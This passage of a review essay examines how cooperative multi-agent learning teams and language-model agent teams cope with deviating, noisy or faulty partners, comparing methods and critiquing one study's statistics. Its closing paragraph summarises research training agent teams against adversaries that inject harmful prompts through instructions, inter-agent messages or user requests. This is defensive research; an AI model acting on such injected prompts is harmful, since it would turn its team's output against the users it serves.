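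In Overcooked, the moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as unfamiliar partners trained to play a Nash equilibrium. Both agents receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as filling the pot. The risk-averse agents may therefore have done more of the work, which isn't the same as cooperating better.

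### Costs compared with random replacement

None of these papers compares its method with training on random partner actions. MIR3's competitors all use adversaries, SRPO's are IPPO and FCP, and those of RQRE-OVI are two versions of the same algorithm without risk aversion. Only their costs can be set side by side:

| Method | Extra computation | Reward lost with normal partners |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Almost none | About 0.03 in football win rate, with wide uncertainty |
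| MIR3 | 3% to 17% more time | None found |
| SRPO | About twice the time of IPPO | Little in tag, a gain in the kitchen |
| RQRE-OVI | Up to 100 rounds of calculation for each equilibrium | Two thirds in Stag Hunt with strong risk aversion, little in Overcooked |

SRPO's extra time falls if the agents are interchangeable, as in the warehouse, because they can share one policy and one adversary.

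Comparing random replacement and SRPO indirectly, through their results against FCP, doesn't work either. Random replacement with a prediction module (E3T) beat FCP in the standard kitchens, and SRPO beat FCP in the kitchen that penalises movement. But FCP's agent failed there because it learned to free-ride, and it has less incentive to free-ride in the standard kitchens, which have no such penalty. Random replacement might reduce free-riding too, since a half-random partner gets less done, but nobody has tried it in the kitchen with the penalty.

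## Whether tolerance of one kind of deviation carries over to others

Most of the experiments so far test a team against the kind of disturbance it trained with, or a similar one. Real teams also face noisy sensors and conditions that differ slightly from the simulation. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) compares 13 disturbances to test whether teams that cope with one also cope with the others.

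### 82,620 tests of ordinary teams

The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. The 18 tasks come from four simulated environments: robot hands, quadrotor swarms, road traffic and power networks. They also varied 15 hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), one at a time. The total of 82,620 experiments is the product of 5 random seeds, 18 tasks, 34 configurations and 27 test conditions, which implies 3,060 trained teams, each tested under all 27 conditions.

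One test has no disturbance and gives the nominal reward. The other 26 apply each disturbance in two ways. The disturbances are:

- Six that replace actions, using the mixture formula from the first section. The replacement is random, the agent's own lowest-rated action or the choice of a learned adversary. Each kind affects either all agents, at a rate of 10%, or one agent, at 20%.
- Six that add errors to what agents observe. The errors are random, calculated to mislead at that moment or chosen by a learned adversary. Again they affect all agents, or one agent with errors twice as large.
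- One that changes the environment, for instance the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. The score is the worst of 50 games.

The study separates two abilities that other papers often treat as one:

$$J^{\text{robust}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J^{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_u\Big].$$

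Robustness is the reward while the disturbance $u$ continues, and resilience is the reward after it stops, starting from the state $s_u$ it left behind. This state is similar to the altered kitchens in Wang and Liu's experiment.

A team can have one without the other. In one quadrotor task, errors in what the aircraft observed kept them from holding their positions precisely, but they recovered well once the errors stopped. In another, the aircraft coped with extra obstacles but did badly when they started unusually close to the goal, because they accelerated too hard and overshot it. (The paper's headings for these two cases are the wrong way round.)

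### Does a better team tolerate more?

Teams with a higher nominal reward usually also scored higher under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances destroyed a larger share of the reward. The link's strength and the share of reward destroyed had a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. When the environment changed, nominal reward itself correlated strongly with both measures, at more than 0.88 for robustness and more than 0.95 for resilience.

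The weakening was much less regular for disturbed actions, at 0.37, which could easily be chance. The figure rises to 0.69 when MADDPG, whose teams tolerated disturbed actions unusually well, is excluded.

This is weak evidence that improving a team's normal play makes it less sensitive to disturbances. The study measures robustness as total reward, so a team that falls from 100 points to 80 counts as more robust than one that falls from 50 to 45. The 34 configurations presumably include some that learned poorly and did badly in every test. A severe disturbance could also leave all teams with similarly low scores, which would weaken the correlation even if good teams kept a small advantage.

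Dedicated training can also greatly improve results under learned attacks while barely changing the win rate without them, as ROMANCE did in StarCraft.

### From actions to observations, and from one agent to all

For every pair of disturbances, the researchers calculated how closely teams' performance under one correlated with their performance under the other. Correlations were significantly lower between disturbances of different types, such as one that affects actions and one that affects observations (analysis of variance, $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness and $14.51$ for resilience, both $p<0.001$). Correlations also differed between pairs with the same scope (both affecting all agents, or both affecting one) and pairs with different scopes ($F(1,142)=4.36$ and $7.00$, both $p<0.05$). They conclude that robustness doesn't generalise across types or scopes, in either direction.

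"Uncorrelated", the word they use for both results, is too strong, since the tests show only that some correlations are lower than others. Suppose scores under observation errors correlated with nominal reward at 0.88, the lower limit for environmental changes. Then the scores under these two disturbances would have to correlate with each other at

$$0.88^2-(1-0.88^2)\approx 0.55$$

or more. Some tolerance probably does carry over, if only because a well-trained team does better at most things.

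The evidence on scope is also weaker than the $p$-values make it look. An $F(1,142)$ test with two groups uses 144 values, which is the number produced by pairing each of the twelve disturbances with all twelve, including itself. The analysis therefore seems to count each of the 66 distinct pairs twice and to include twelve perfect correlations of a disturbance with itself. With only those 66 values and the same spread, the two $F$ values would be about 2.0 and 3.2, below the 4.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. The result on types seems to have the same double counting but would remain significant after correction, with $F$ values of about 4.7 and 7.1 against a threshold of 3.1.

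The size of the perturbation also varies with its scope. In a team of two, replacing 10% of everyone's actions and replacing 20% of one agent's give the same average number of replacements. In the largest power network, which has 38 agents, replacing 10% of everyone's actions gives 3.8 replacements per step, while replacing 20% of one agent's gives 0.2. The researchers use their result to explain why M3DDPG, which trains agents against small changes to everyone's actions, fails against a large change to one agent's. The difference in size alone might explain that failure.

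### Exploration without deliberate injection

Agents try unusual actions while they learn, so their partners see some deviations even in plain self-play. MADDPG adds random noise to each agent's actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO give agents a bonus for unpredictability, but their policies still become fairly predictable towards the end. The researchers think this difference is why MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions. They attribute the MAPPO and HAPPO teams' better handling of disturbed observations to a centralised critic, a network that estimates future reward for the whole team during training.

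If MADDPG's noise works like mild perturbed training, more noise should give more tolerance, at least up to a point. The researchers tried noise levels from 0.001 to 1 and found that the effect depended on the task, and that large amounts could spoil a well-trained policy. Their measure combines all 13 disturbances, so it could hide a benefit limited to disturbed actions. MADDPG also differs from the other two algorithms in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that noise is the reason for its tolerance.

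More exploration did help MAPPO and HAPPO. The table compares this with the other training choices that had a consistent effect. The last column gives the average improvement across nominal reward, robustness and resilience, divided by its standard error.

| Choice | Improvement ÷ error |
|---|---|
| A higher learning rate for the critic | 10.0 |
| No GAE, a common way of estimating how much better an action was than expected | 7.4 |
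| A separate network for each agent | 7.0 |
| More exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | 6.6 |
| Leaky ReLU, which keeps inactive units in the network learning | 6.3 |
| Keeping the best saved version instead of the last | 6.2 |
| No PopArt, a method of rescaling reward estimates | 4.8 |

These ratios probably overstate the certainty, because they seem to have been calculated as if the three measures of the same team were independent. But even if the three always moved together, every ratio would stay above 2.7.

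Separate networks weren't always better than a shared one, which helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. Keeping the best saved version raised robustness by 13.6% but nominal reward by only 2.9%. Choosing that version requires testing the saved versions under the disturbances, so the method helps only designers who can simulate those disturbances in advance.

With the best settings for each task, nominal reward rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The researchers chose those settings using the same measures, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. ERNIE, one of MIR3's competitors, is a better check because it used settings chosen for the ordinary algorithms, and it improved by 89%, 66% and 83%. Gains this large are a reason for caution about the comparisons in earlier sections, where researchers may have tuned a new method more carefully than its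 competitors.

### Why training could give a different answer

The study trained its main teams without injected disturbances, so its correlations describe tolerance that arose without deliberate training. They don't show whether training with one disturbance prepares a team for another. The ERNIE experiment doesn't show this either, because it compares ERNIE only with a better-tuned version of itself.

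The handover robots show how the two questions can have different answers. Receivers learned to wait only when trained with delays, so comparing receivers trained without delays could not show what else waiting helps with. Waiting might, for instance, also help when a partner brings the parcel to a slightly different place.

Practice with deviating partners could also make a team more sensitive to bad sensors. Take the tight and loose example, with a partner that slips 10% of the time, and suppose the learner can see whether it has slipped before responding. A learner that plays tight after normal behaviour and loose after a slip averages 9.6 points, against 9.0 for always playing tight. If its sensor gives the wrong reading with probability $e$, the average becomes

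$$0.9(10-2e)+0.1(6-6e)=9.6-2.4e.$$

At $e=0.25$ its advantage is gone. Always playing tight and always playing loose don't depend on the sensor, so neither loses anything. This may be why EIR-MAPPO teams, whose agents are trained to judge their teammates from what they observe, withstand disturbed actions but remain vulnerable to disturbed observations, as *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes.

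Training carries over to other kinds of deviation in some cases. In StarCraft, training against random attacks also helped against learned ones, and training with randomly hidden observations helped teams that were missing a unit. Hidden observations and missing units are similar in that both can force a team to manage without a teammate, either because it can't see the teammate or because it has lost it.

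### Language-model teams: silence and wrong answers

Language-model agents make the same question practical, because they often depend on reports from other agents. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested 13 models on 1,000 tasks in which one agent must collect facts from several colleagues. In each faulty version, one colleague misses the first request, gives an answer that is too vague, or answers about the wrong thing, such as April instead of March. The agent can always get the right fact by asking again. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

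| Model | Reliable | No reply | Vague reply | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 45.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 51.9 | 90.5 | 45.5 |

How well a model copes with missing replies is a poor guide to how well it copes with plausible wrong ones. Across all 13 models, the accuracy lost to replies about the wrong thing correlates at 0.81 with the accuracy lost to vague replies, but at only 0.15 with the accuracy lost to missing replies. Most models lost so little accuracy to missing replies, however, that a strong correlation was hardly possible. An agent can't overlook a missing reply, whereas it has to check a wrong one to notice the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol followed up on replies about the wrong thing in 47% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 91%.

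Faults also do more damage together than expected from their separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.6% of tasks containing all three faults, compared with about 35% if the effects were independent. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 45.2%, compared with about 66%.

Huang and colleagues introduced faults only in testing. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, introduced them during training, but only for a single learner with fixed peers. They used reinforcement learning to train small models that saw the answers and reasoning of two peers, one always right and one always wrong. After training, they either swapped the two peers' reliability or made both wrong. The table gives accuracies in per cent and also includes the same models trained without peers.

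| Model and task | Trained alone | One peer wrong | Swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 64.9 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama, maths | 37.8 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, code | 63.5 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama, code | 43.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 20.3 |

The models' tolerance carried over to swapped peers but not to cases where both peers were wrong, in which they did worse than a model trained alone. In training, one of the two answers was always correct, so a model only had to recognise the better argument and had little reason to solve the problem itself. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 37 maths and 74 coding questions, so the gaps in maths (six and two questions) may be due to chance, but those in coding (23 and 17) are too large for that.

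Zhou and colleagues also had models summarise each peer's record before seeing the new answers. With an added reward for naming the reliable peer, accuracy reached 100% on both tasks. But relying on past behaviour is risky when faults move between agents. Gemini 3 Flash, which used the summaries without extra training, lost more than 40% of its accuracy when the reliable and unreliable peers swapped.

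Broader training can protect against several faults at once. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of three language-model agents against attackers that kept inventing new harmful prompts. The trained teams produced harmful output less often than untrained ones, whether the attack came through an agent's instructions, messages between agents or the user's request. On ordinary tasks, teams of the smaller model lost at most 3% accuracy, and teams of the larger one improved. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports no loss on standard tests after training a single agent with unpredictable users and failing tools. These disturbances were made gradually harder during training, but every task remained solvable.
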